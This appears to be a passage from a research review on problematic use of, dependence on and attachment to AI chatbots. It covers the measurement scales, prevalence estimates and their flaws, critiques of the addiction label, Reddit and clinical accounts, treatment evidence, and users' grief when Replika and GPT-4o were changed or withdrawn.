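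The PUCAI-6 (Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence) has six statements, covering preoccupation, loss of control, mood regulation, tolerance, withdrawal and conflict. These are close to Griffiths's list of components. People rate each statement from "very rarely" to "very often". Two studies of personality quote statements from what appears to be the same scale, reworded to refer to generative AI. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* quotes "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success", and *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* quotes "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more".

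Often trying and failing to cut down on AI is better evidence of addiction than wanting to use it more and more, because it shows, by definition, some trouble with control. Wanting to use AI more may also reflect trouble with control, or the person may have just discovered that it helps with a task such as fixing spreadsheets. Both studies average the six answers, so enthusiasm can raise a person's score as much as a failed attempt to stop.

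The Generative AI Dependency Scale was designed with part of this problem in mind. It began as 30 statements based on research into internet and smartphone addiction, and was cut to 11 after six studies with 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. These cover cognitive preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. Alkan and colleagues explain that the developers left out tolerance because using generative AI more efficiently need not follow the pattern of tolerance seen in other addictions. Someone skilled with a chatbot may use it more because they get more done in each hour, unlike a drinker with tolerance, who gets less from each drink.

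The developers also dropped mood regulation because it overlapped with negative consequences. This is harder to defend, since a chatbot can lift somebody's mood without doing harm, and people who are emotionally dependent on one use it mainly for that.

The withdrawal statements describe discomfort when AI is unavailable. A programmer who can't finish a job during an outage or a person craving a conversation might agree with them. Alkan and colleagues define dependency as difficulty in functioning, thinking or completing tasks without AI, so by their definition the scale measures something closer to task reliance than to drug addiction. Their sample of 640 people included 48 who said they did not use AI.

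### From scores to percentages

To estimate prevalence from a questionnaire, researchers must first decide which scores count as addiction. The Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, from which several AI scales derive, has six statements rated from 1 to 5, where 3 means "sometimes". Its developers suggested a lenient rule, which requires a score of at least 3 on four of the statements, and a strict rule, which requires at least 3 on all six.

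If everyone had an even chance of scoring 3 or more on each statement, and the answers were unrelated, 34 per cent of people would qualify under the lenient rule and less than 2 per cent under the strict one. In practice, people who score high on one statement tend to score high on the others, which would narrow the gap, but researchers could still get very different figures from the same data.

Even a good questionnaire will exaggerate a rare problem. Imagine that 2 per cent of users are truly addicted, and that a scale correctly classifies 90 per cent of them and 90 per cent of everyone else. It would label 11.6 per cent of users as addicted:

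0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%

Only about one in six of those people would actually be addicted.

### Published estimates

The most cited figures come from Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13. Huang and colleagues surveyed 5,057 of them and found that 17.14 per cent were dependent on AI. A semester later they surveyed 3,843 and found that 24.19 per cent were dependent. They measured dependence with five statements about core symptoms of smartphone addiction, adapted to AI. Vasiliu's review, which reports the figures, does not give the score that counted as dependence.

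If each percentage refers to the full sample at the time, about 867 adolescents were classed as dependent in the first survey and 930 in the second. Some of the increase in the percentage could come from adolescents without a problem dropping out of the study. Dropout can't explain all of it, because even if every dependent adolescent from the first survey had stayed, they would have made up only 22.6 per cent of the second sample. Chatbots were also spreading quickly, so more of the students may have started using them.

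*Generative AI dependency* (Revesai, 2025) studied 248 undergraduates at a university in Zimbabwe and found "addictive patterns" in 32.7 per cent. It combined a survey with interviews, usage tracking and academic records, which is an advantage over most of this research. The students with addictive patterns averaged 18.3 interactions with AI a day, which is not many for someone who uses a chatbot to write essays. Of these students, 65.8 per cent reported failing to cut down, the most direct sign of lost control, so about a third did not report it.

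A third estimate came from sorting people into groups, with no cut-off at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, surveyed 1,872 students who used AI. They ran a latent profile analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups:

| Group | Share of students |
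|---|---|
| Low risk, with well-managed use | 39.9% |
| Anxious and dependent on AI | 25.7% |
| Heavy use and disturbed sleep | 19.8% |
| High risk, with poorly controlled use | 14.6% |

Three of the six measures that defined the groups were loss of control over AI, compulsive use and avoidance of academic work. The other three were academic anxiety, sleep problems and psychological distress, which students who never use AI can also have. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the groups as profiles of both AI use and mental health. Their results do not show that 14.6 per cent of students are addicted to AI, or that 60.1 per cent are if everyone outside the low-risk group is counted.

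These studies can't establish whether AI dependence is more common in Zimbabwe than in China, or among 20-year-olds than 13-year-olds. The samples differ in age, country and date and, more importantly, the researchers measured different things. None of the samples represents a national population, so the figures can't show how many people in either country are affected.

### One word for different conditions

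*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, the 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, found similar confusion across the field. The reviewers searched for studies in July 2025 and included 37. Twenty of the studies sampled college or university students, and 17 of the 37 came from China. Most were cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned people only once.

The reviewers identified three strands of research: behavioural addiction or compulsive use, overreliance on AI for thinking and work, and emotional dependence. Eight studies did not define the problem. In the others, researchers often said they were studying one condition but asked about another. Of six studies meant to examine emotional dependence, four used addiction-style questions and only one had questions mainly about emotional attachment. Of seven studies of overreliance that the reviewers classified, two had questions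 mainly about overreliance.

One questionnaire included the statements "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A compulsive user might agree strongly with the first, a lonely person with the second and a librarian with the third. If researchers add up the answers, all three could get the same score, so an average of such scores would be hard to interpret.

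Researchers studying Replika users took seven statements from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another scale, Dependence on AI, covers feelings of vulnerability, the need to keep up an image and fear of becoming obsolete, so someone who worries that AI will take their job could appear dependent on it. The reviewers found that five further studies used this scale.

Many researchers reword an existing scale, perhaps because it is quick. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* adapted a ten-statement smartphone scale for Chinese school students, mostly by replacing references to smartphones. The researchers did not assume that problematic AI use and problematic smartphone use were equivalent. For *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people first. Their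 20 statements cover lack of control, withdrawal symptoms, changes in mood and negative effects.

The reviewers also think that addiction questions miss problems specific to chatbots, such as coming to prefer a chatbot's company to other people's. They recommend treating reliance as a problem only when it brings impairment, loss of control or distress, so that delegating tasks efficiently doesn't count as a mild illness.

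### Addicted to friends

Researchers can't establish that ChatGPT addiction exists by taking a list of addiction symptoms, replacing "alcohol" with "ChatGPT", and finding that some people agree with the statements. The questionnaire already assumes that agreeing is a symptom of addiction, so the results can't confirm it. Vasiliu calls this a risk of "conceptual tautology". Comparing a new scale with an older one doesn't remove the problem. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, for instance, correlated with an existing AI addiction scale, which its developers cited as evidence that it was valid.

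Liam Satchell and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a satirical study in 2021. They reworded statements from widely cited social media addiction scales so that they described spending time with friends in person, then gave the resulting Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire to 807 people.

The questionnaire passed the usual tests. A factor analysis found three groups of statements, people gave similar answers four weeks later (the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.86), and the scores were related to personality in plausible ways. Using the same kind of cut-off as studies of social media, Satchell and colleagues classified 69 per cent of the sample as addicted to their friends.

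Some people may still be addicted to social media or chatbots, but a questionnaire that also labels healthy people as addicted can't identify them. Satchell and colleagues' result means that good reliability and a neat factor structure are very weak evidence of addiction, because a questionnaire about an ordinary and mostly healthy activity can have both. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking the same people the same questions about AI, friends and a favourite hobby. A far higher score for AI than for the other two would be more informative than a high AI score alone.

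### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue more broadly against the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They first point out that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, especially when people adopted them quickly, so they are not surprised that researchers now ask whether ChatGPT is addictive. This history is a reason for caution, but it has little bearing on whether the worry is correct, since people were right to worry about cigarettes and slot machines.

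They point out that at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction exist, all following the criteria for substance use disorders. Bursa's *Study* (2025) quotes Ciudad-Fernández comparing this to "diagnosing dance addiction using the same criteria as heroin". Researchers have in fact proposed a dance addiction, based on a sample of salsa and ballroom dancers. Billieux had already made the general case against reusing substance use criteria, with Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*.

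A defender of the scales could reply that the criteria for gambling disorder also resemble those for drugs, and few psychiatrists now reject that diagnosis. Which criteria a scale uses therefore matters more than their shared origin. In 2007 John Charlton and Ian Danforth studied players of an online game and found that some supposed signs of addiction, including tolerance and thinking about the game often, were better explained by high engagement. They found that conflict with the rest of life, withdrawal and relapse were more specific to addiction.

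More recent research on social media supports a similar distinction. According to Diari Valencia's *UV debunks myth about social media*, Ciudad-Fernández led a study of more than 190,000 young people which concluded that loss of control is a better warning sign than hours of use or thinking about Instagram on waking. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions the common practice of adding all the criteria into one score. The objection is therefore strongest against scales that weight enthusiasm and impairment equally, and much weaker against a question about repeated failure to cut down.

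Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues base their critique on the premise that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impairment. They believe that research on chatbots lacks such evidence. Their standard seems reasonable and is close to what the diagnostic manuals require, but it is hard for a young field to meet because researchers have mostly surveyed students rather than people who have sought help. If severe cases are rare, a survey of 300 undergraduates might include one or none.

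Some evidence now bears on this premise. Revesai's students reported that they had failed to cut down and kept using AI even though they recognised the damage to their studies. In Vietnam, a survey of 2,602 ChatGPT users linked compulsive use with anxiety, burnout and poor sleep. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a study of medical students, found that dependent use had correlations of about 0.28 with stress, 0.32 with depression and 0.34 with anxiety. But these are self-reports from one point in time, and a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation. These findings justify looking more carefully for impaired control, but they don't yet meet the standard that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues set.

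The last part of the argument is that a premature label does harm by stigmatising users and encouraging needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. Withholding a label can also do harm if people who can't stop are told they don't have a problem. The term "problematic use" avoids much of this difficulty, because a clinician can help someone who is failing a course without first deciding whether they are addicted.

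The critique holds for most current scales and the headline percentages that come from them. It does not show that no one is addicted, despite Bursa's headline that AI chatbots "are not addictive". It also concerns ChatGPT and similar assistants more than companion chatbots, whose users might differ a good deal from students seeking help with essays.

### People who call themselves addicted

An alternative is to ask people whether they are addicted. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood tested this for Instagram in a 2025 paper, *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*. Of 380 adult users in the United States, 18 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent reported enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction.

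Anderson and Wood argue that many of these people have a strong habit. Someone who opens Instagram whenever they wait for a lift may do so automatically, without craving it or suffering when they stop. They also found that American news articles mentioned social media "addiction" far more often than social media "habits", so users may have learned to call themselves addicted.

In an experiment with 824 Instagram users, researchers led some participants to think of their use as an addiction. Those participants felt less in control of their use and blamed themselves more for overusing the app. This supports the worry that the addiction label does harm, although the experiment measured how much control people believed they had, not how they behaved afterwards.

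The claim that people overestimate their addiction assumes that the symptom scale is more accurate than users' own judgment. Such scales have weaknesses, so some of the 16-percentage-point gap could come from people whose problem the scale did not detect. Still, the gap is large enough that researchers should not treat "I'm addicted to my chatbot" as a diagnosis, whether it appears in a survey or a Reddit post. Anderson and Wood did not study chatbots, and people may judge addiction to chatbots more or less accurately than addiction to Instagram.

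### Does distress come first?

Many surveys find that people who score higher for AI dependence are also more anxious, depressed or lonely. The dependence could cause the distress, the distress could lead people to AI, or something else, such as trouble at school, could cause both. Researchers can learn more by questioning the same people twice and asking which problem predicts a later change in the other. A simple version of the model that they use has two equations:

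later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier distress

later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier dependence

If distressed people tend to become more dependent, b will be positive. If dependence tends to make people more distressed, d will be positive.

Huang and colleagues applied this kind of model to their Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. With 3,843 participants, the study would probably have detected even a small effect in that direction. Using AI to escape bad feelings or for company helped explain the link from distress to dependence, but using it for entertainment or to get things done did not.

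This is some of the best evidence that AI dependence can be a result of distress, and it fits Vasiliu's suggestion that problematic use is often a way of coping. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* notes that studies of internet addiction, by contrast, have found effects in both directions. But Huang and colleagues followed the adolescents for only one semester, and harm might take longer to appear. Their model also can't rule out a third cause that changed during the semester, such as bullying. Nagata and colleagues describe longitudinal research on adolescents as especially limited.

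*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times. Surprisingly, those who scored higher for dependence were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which in turn was linked to fewer symptoms of anxiety. The researchers suggest that their scale, which asks about insecurity without AI and fear of being replaced by it, may partly identify students who are engaged with their work, and they do not conclude that dependence protects people.

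Loneliness may relate to AI use differently than anxiety and depression do. In a study reported in 2026, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults repeatedly over a year. People who turned to chatbots for companionship tended to feel more isolated later, and people who felt isolated tended to turn to chatbots more. If that is right, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other. The result doesn't contradict the Chinese study, because using a chatbot for company is not the same as being dependent on AI, and the two teams studied different age groups and different kinds of distress.

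Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford. The researchers also examined what people discuss with companions, using chat transcripts donated by 244 of the respondents. Heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they used the chatbots mainly for companionship. People who found their use meaningful or took pride in it reported higher well-being.

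The researchers suspect a vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to AI and then see even less of other people. Their survey can't confirm this, despite the article's title, because it measured use and well-being at the same time. People might confide in a chatbot because they already feel bad.

The transcripts also give reason to doubt questionnaires. Just under 12 per cent of participants named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but slightly more than half described a chatbot as something like a friend, companion or partner. More than 80 per cent of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support. A researcher who asked only about motives would have missed most of the emotional use, although people who donate transcripts may not be typical.

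### How many drug users become dependent?

If chatbots were as addictive as drugs, one might expect a similar share of their users to become dependent. The usual figures for drugs come from two large American studies. James Anthony and colleagues (1994) used interviews with about 8,000 people aged 15 to 54 to calculate what share of those who had ever tried each drug had met the criteria for dependence at some point. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used interviews with about 43,000 adults to estimate the chance that a user would ever become dependent.

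| Drug | Anthony and colleagues | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

Compared with these figures, Revesai's 32.7 per cent would make generative AI about as addictive as tobacco and more addictive than heroin. The comparison is clearly flawed, because by the same reasoning Satchell and colleagues' 69 per cent would make friends slightly more addictive than nicotine.

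Estimates of how many users become dependent vary partly with who counts as a user. The two estimates for tobacco differ so much partly because Lopez-Quintero and colleagues counted people as smokers only if they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes (or used a comparable amount of other tobacco), whereas Anthony and colleagues included people who had tried it once. Surveys of AI dependence usually question current users. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, 40 soon lose interest, and 12 of the other 60 become dependent. A survey of current users would give a rate of 20 per cent, but counting everyone who had tried the chatbot, as Anthony and colleagues did for tobacco, would give 12 per cent.

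The periods covered also differ, which could bias the comparison in the other direction. The drug figures cover people's whole lives up to the interview or beyond, so they include people who have since recovered. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so some people who will eventually have trouble with chatbots may not have it yet.

The drug studies used interviews about diagnostic criteria in nationally representative samples, while most AI studies used brief questionnaires in samples of students, with cut-offs that nobody has checked against a clinical assessment. The drug figures also reflect more than a drug's chemical effects. Tobacco is legal, cheap and easy to use many times a day, which helps explain why a larger share of tobacco users than heroin users become dependent. Chatbots are also cheap and always available, so a high rate of dependence on them would not show that they act on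 the brain as heroin does.

Gaming is a closer comparison. In 2021 Matthew Stevens and colleagues combined 53 studies of gaming disorder and estimated that it affected about 3 per cent of people. In the studies with better sampling, the estimate was about 2 per cent. Early estimates for AI may also fall once researchers survey representative samples and require evidence of impairment.

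## Users' accounts, clinical cases and the sudden loss of a chatbot

People who feel addicted to chatbots have written about it at length on Reddit, and psychiatrists have begun to publish cases. These accounts include details that questionnaire scores leave out, such as how someone tried to stop and what happened next. Some describe what it was like when a company suddenly altered or withdrew a chatbot its users had grown attached to.

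### Three patterns on Reddit

Shen and Yoon's "strong case for AI addiction" is based on posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and April 2025. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched the forums for discussions of addiction and kept the 334 of 794 entries in which people described a problem of their own. Three coders sorted these entries by type.

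The largest group, with 125 entries, was people absorbed in role-play. They invented characters and storylines and often preferred them to their own lives. One person spent whole days writing prompts and reading the results, neglecting schoolwork. Maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life, came up in 22 entries. One of these people had struggled with it long before downloading Character.AI, but said the app made it far more intense.

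In another 86 entries, people treated a chatbot as a friend, relative or partner. Many were lonely. One, who had moved away and gone years without much human kindness, cried at the chatbot's replies.

Only 13 entries described endless questioning. One of these users said AI search had damaged their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube. They tried to stop but kept wanting to look things up. The other 110 entries had no identifiable type. When an entry contained both role-play and companionship, the coders often had to choose between them.

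Shen and colleagues think all three groups respond to what they call the "AI Genie", a chatbot's ability to give people almost exactly what they ask for with almost no effort. This differs from the appeal of a slot machine, whose payouts are unpredictable. Someone who can request exactly the story they want should have small prediction errors, although each new story may still surprise them.

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom.

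| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (the chatbot dominates thoughts and behaviour) | 109 | 55% |
| Conflict with other parts of life | 63 | 32% |
| Difficulty managing emotions | 47 | 24% |
| Relapse or failure to cut down | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% |
| Changes in mental abilities | 24 | 12% |

Salience may reflect only enthusiasm, as with Charlton and Danforth's gamers. Relapse is better evidence of addiction, but it appeared in only 13 per cent of all entries. Tolerance, one of Griffiths's six components, is missing from the list. These low figures don't show that the symptoms were rare, because nobody asked the users about them and people leave things out of Reddit posts.

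One user reported repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app, no longer enjoying old hobbies, feeling physical pain in the chest when doing anything else, and finding relief only in chatting. This account resembles the invented student who reinstalls her companion app and fails a course. Two people dreamed that they had gone back to using a chatbot, as recovering drug users sometimes dream of taking drugs. One of them woke up believing that a "streak" of days without AI was over. Online recovery groups use the same word, and some of the forums in the study were about addiction, so users may have learned there how to describe their experience.

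Sexual content featured in 23 entries, about 7 per cent. Shen and colleagues do not treat it as a separate type because it wasn't strongly tied to any of the three types. Some users left Character.AI for services without content filters. Another reinstalled a chatbot app in a doctor's waiting room, used it for 25 minutes, then felt guilty and sick and deleted it again. This looks compulsive, but the compulsion may not be specific to AI. One user had already struggled with pornography for years, and for someone like that a chatbot may be another outlet for the same problem.

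### What users said helped them stop

In 79 entries, people said whether an approach they had tried worked. The most common was to cut down or quit, often by deleting the app. Of the 28 people who tried this, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. One had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account but had not managed to stay away.

Role-players did better with substitutes, such as writing stories by hand, drawing, playing games, role-playing with other people or taking up a hobby that one of their characters had. In 18 of the 19 entries about these substitutes, users called them helpful. Spending more time with friends seemed to work for people attached to a companion. All four who tried it said it helped, while all three role-players who tried it said it didn't. If the two groups responded alike, a split this clean would occur by chance only once in 35 times. But Shen and colleagues compared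 several strategies, which made it more likely that at least one such difference would appear by chance, and they call this part of their work exploratory.

Differences in who posts could alone make substitutes look better than quitting. Someone who can't quit has a reason to post and ask for help, while someone who took up drawing and found it made no difference has little reason to mention it. A substitute may also leave part of the problem in place if a person who used to spend all evening in a fantasy world with a chatbot now spends all evening there with a notebook.

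### Teenagers on Character.AI

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) drew on posts collected from the Character.AI forum between January 2023 and April 2025. The researchers used a language model to pick out posts by users who appeared to be 13 to 17, then checked the results by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

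The teenagers often began by looking for support or a creative outlet. Some later described strong attachments and all six of Griffiths's components, including escalating use, distress when they stopped, and relapse after trying to quit. They reported losing sleep, doing worse at school and neglecting people they knew. Those who quit or cut down usually did so after recognising the harm, after becoming busier offline, or out of frustration with the platform's restrictions. Teenagers who left because a content filter frustrated them do not seem to have felt a powerful compulsion to keep using the chatbot. The users in the other study who moved to unfiltered services behaved more as an addicted person would when their supply was cut off.

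Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts containing words such as "addict", "craving", "quit" and "unhealthy", or the phrase "I can't live without", then analysed how the posts fitted Griffiths's model. This method was likely to turn up symptoms of addiction. It is a reasonable way to find and learn about troubled users, but it can't show that their experience is typical of teenagers on Character.AI.

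The number of posts also cannot establish how common the problem is, which would take a survey. The forum has more than 2.5 million members, so the 291 accounts represent about one member in 8,600. The true rate could be far higher because most people with a problem never post about it, though some of those who do may be exaggerating or joking.

Posts are also poor evidence about causes. Many people attached to companions say they are lonely, but many untroubled users may be lonely too, and neither study had a comparison group of untroubled users. Even when people write that loneliness came first, they are reconstructing events from memory, often at a low point.

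In the posts, many people independently describe wanting to stop, deleting an app, reinstalling it and neglecting sleep or school. Shen and colleagues cite this pattern in reply to critics who see no robust evidence of impaired control or harm. It is only a partial answer, because nobody has checked the accounts against usage records or a clinical interview. But it seems very unlikely that all these people are mistaken about having repeatedly failed to quit, so some chatbot use is probably compulsive.

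### Young adults who call themselves dependent

People who say they depend on AI often don't mean that they are addicted to it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week, recruited through an online research panel and a newsletter for interns. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed at least somewhat that they were dependent on AI.

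Those 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales. They used chatbots more often than the others did. They typically answered 5 out of 5 when asked whether they used them to make life easier, but only 2 when asked whether they used them to manage their feelings. They described dependence as using AI constantly, saving time and effort with it, and handing tasks over to it. They worried that their abilities were declining, and some felt inadequate as a result.

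Anderson and Wood, who found a similar gap among Instagram users, concluded that people overestimate their addiction. Milton and colleagues instead think the scales miss what young people experience. Both could be right about the people they studied. Someone who can no longer write a difficult email without ChatGPT has a real problem that a scale based on gambling or smartphone use may not detect, but the problem is task reliance rather than addiction.

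### Published cases

The case of the man with five virtual lovers comes from *ChatGPT Addiction* (Lin, 2024), in the *Taiwanese Journal of Psychiatry*. As Vasiliu retells it, the man had no history of addiction. He modelled all five lovers on the looks and personality of an idol he admired, and kept adding details. He was already infatuated with the real idol, and the chats made the infatuation worse.

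With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and ruled out romantic themes. He improved gradually over the next ten days while still using ChatGPT, which suggests that his problem was with these particular relationships rather than with chatting itself. Lembke's approach to addiction, by contrast, begins with abstinence. One case isn't enough to show which approach is better, and the patient might have recovered anyway, since he was motivated and had professional help.

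Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a Canadian patient in her mid-twenties with a very different problem. She had generalised anxiety disorder and depression but had always done well socially and at work. She came to use ChatGPT to write emails, interpret what other people meant, predict the future and make decisions, and grew uncomfortable doing these things alone. Armstrong calls this functional dependence. It combines reliance on the chatbot for tasks with a pattern therapists often see in anxious people, who ask relatives or doctors for reassurance, feel better briefly and then need to ask again. A chatbot will answer the same question repeatedly, so it may make this cycle especially easy to continue.

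Reports from clinics are mixed. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Korean psychiatrists described patients who spent most of the day talking to a chatbot or felt that it understood them better than their families did. One psychiatrist noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever their illness returned, and thought this might help predict relapses. If so, heavy use would sometimes be a sign of another illness rather than a disorder in itself. Other patients benefited, including one who had rarely confided in anyone but began to speak more openly in treatment after practising with a chatbot.

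Case reports are also a skewed sample, because psychiatrists see only people who seek help and write up the unusual ones. But a clinician, unlike a researcher reading Reddit, can check a patient's history and look for other illnesses. Both patients described in detail had a history of depression, which fits the survey evidence that distress often comes before dependence on AI.

### Treatment

No treatment for compulsive chatbot use appears to have been tested in a trial. Vasiliu, who searched the literature up to January 2026, found no evidence-based therapy and suggests borrowing from the treatment of internet and social media addiction, including cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, October 2026) also reported no validated treatment for "AI attachment dysregulation", a proposed name for serious and repeated difficulty in adjusting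 one's relationship with a particular AI.

The closest good evidence concerns gaming and the internet. In 2019 Klaus Wölfling and colleagues published a trial with 143 men in Germany and Austria, half of whom received CBT designed for internet and computer game addiction. About 69 per cent of the treated men recovered, compared with 24 per cent of those on a waiting list. Similar treatment might well help someone who can't stop role-playing with a chatbot, but for Armstrong's patient an established approach to anxiety would make more sense, such as practising small decisions without checking them first.

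Lakhan recommends that clinicians begin by asking what the relationship with the chatbot provides, what has changed, and what the person wants help with. A disabled or isolated person may find the chatbot hard to replace, and telling them to delete the app could do more harm than good.

### Replika in 2023

Companies have several times taken a companion chatbot away from many users at once. These episodes are a kind of natural experiment, because the users didn't choose when to stop.

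On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

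De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from before and after the change and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterwards. They also surveyed 101 active users, who felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend and expected to mourn it more than any other technology. The researchers recruited these users from Replika forums, so the sample probably overrepresents the most devoted.

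Discussing a separate study of Reddit threads about the same event, Vasiliu describes the users' grief, anger and distress as "withdrawal-like" and suggests a pattern similar to behavioural addiction. But people react the same way when a marriage ends or a dog dies.

### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some people had come to regard it as a friend or partner. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which found that such relationships can begin unintentionally. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. After protests, it restored the old model for paying users within days.

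OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time permanently and with two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. But by then most users couldn't choose it because they didn't have a paid subscription.

Some users experienced the switch to GPT-5 as a death or disappearance. In *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, one person who regarded ChatGPT as a close friend wrote, "she is not there anymore". Lakhan summarises a larger study by De Freitas and colleagues of the 2023 and 2025 episodes. They analysed 54,861 posts and surveyed 1,452 people. Users reported feeling sad, feeling that they had lost a friend or partner, and trying to recreate the old companion.

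*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) looks for the same reaction to 19 changes or shutdowns in forums devoted to the platforms. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises the study as finding that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately. Several of these reactions were worse when the change broke the continuity of the relationship or when the company did little to help users through it. The results are averages for whole forums, so part of the rise could come from upset users posting more while contented users stayed silent.

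The finding about support suggests that the warning OpenAI gave in 2026 might have made the loss easier for users. Comparing the two withdrawals could test this, although users who had already lost GPT-4o once may have prepared themselves or moved elsewhere. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform had yet deliberately designed an ending for these relationships, and that users were left without closure.

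### Withdrawal, grief or a customer's anger?

*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper about mental health apps, raises three possible explanations for the distress in these episodes: grief, withdrawal, and a consumer's reaction to losing a service. Replika's subscribers had paid about $70 a year, or $300 for life, for features that included erotic role-play.

The explanations make different predictions.

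| | Withdrawal | Grief | Customer's anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should be most upset? | The heaviest users | Those closest to the companion | Those who lost most of what they paid for |
| What should help? | Any chatbot with the same effect | Time, or the return of that companion | A refund or a rival product |
| How long should it last? | Days or weeks | Often months, in waves | Until the company makes amends or the customer moves on |
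| Should it occur if the user chose to stop? | Yes | Sometimes | No |

All three explanations predict that people will feel better if the company restores the old version, so the relief of Replika and GPT-4o users who got their companions back does not help distinguish between the explanations.

The GPT-4o episode is hard to explain as withdrawal from chatbots, because people could still talk to ChatGPT for as long as they liked. Someone who depended on the activity itself should have been satisfied with GPT-5. Withdrawal could still be the explanation if users depended on GPT-4o's warmth and GPT-5 lacked it, much as a smoker may still crave nicotine after a nicotine-free cigarette. In that case, another equally warm chatbot should have brought relief. If users tried one and still missed their old companion, grief would be the better explanation. Their attempts to recreate the same personality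 point towards grief, although they might just have wanted to recover a style they liked.

Withdrawal is more plausible for Replika users, because the company removed the activity itself. It is also more plausible for the Reddit users who felt anxious or in pain after choosing to stop, since they had no company to be angry with. But they might have been missing their characters, and their posts don't show whether the feelings passed within weeks.

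Brain scans might not settle the question either, because yearning for a dead relative and craving a drug may look alike in a scanner. In 2008 Mary-Frances O'Connor and colleagues scanned 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer. When they saw reminders of the woman they had lost, those with unusually persistent grief had more activity than the others in the nucleus accumbens, a region that also responds to drug cues.

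Lakhan proposes comparing people's reactions to a familiar AI personality and an unfamiliar one, matched as closely as possible for ability, speed and access to the user's information. If people were upset only at losing practical help, the unfamiliar assistant should satisfy them just as well. Researchers would also study ordinary outages, which interrupt the service without changing the companion. Heavy users in withdrawal should suffer during an outage, whereas people who fear losing a companion should calm down once they know it is coming back.

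### The four functions of attachment

Psychologists describe attachment in terms of four functions. A person who is attached to someone seeks to be near them (proximity seeking), protests at being separated from them (separation protest), turns to them for comfort when upset (safe haven), and draws confidence from them to explore the world (secure base).

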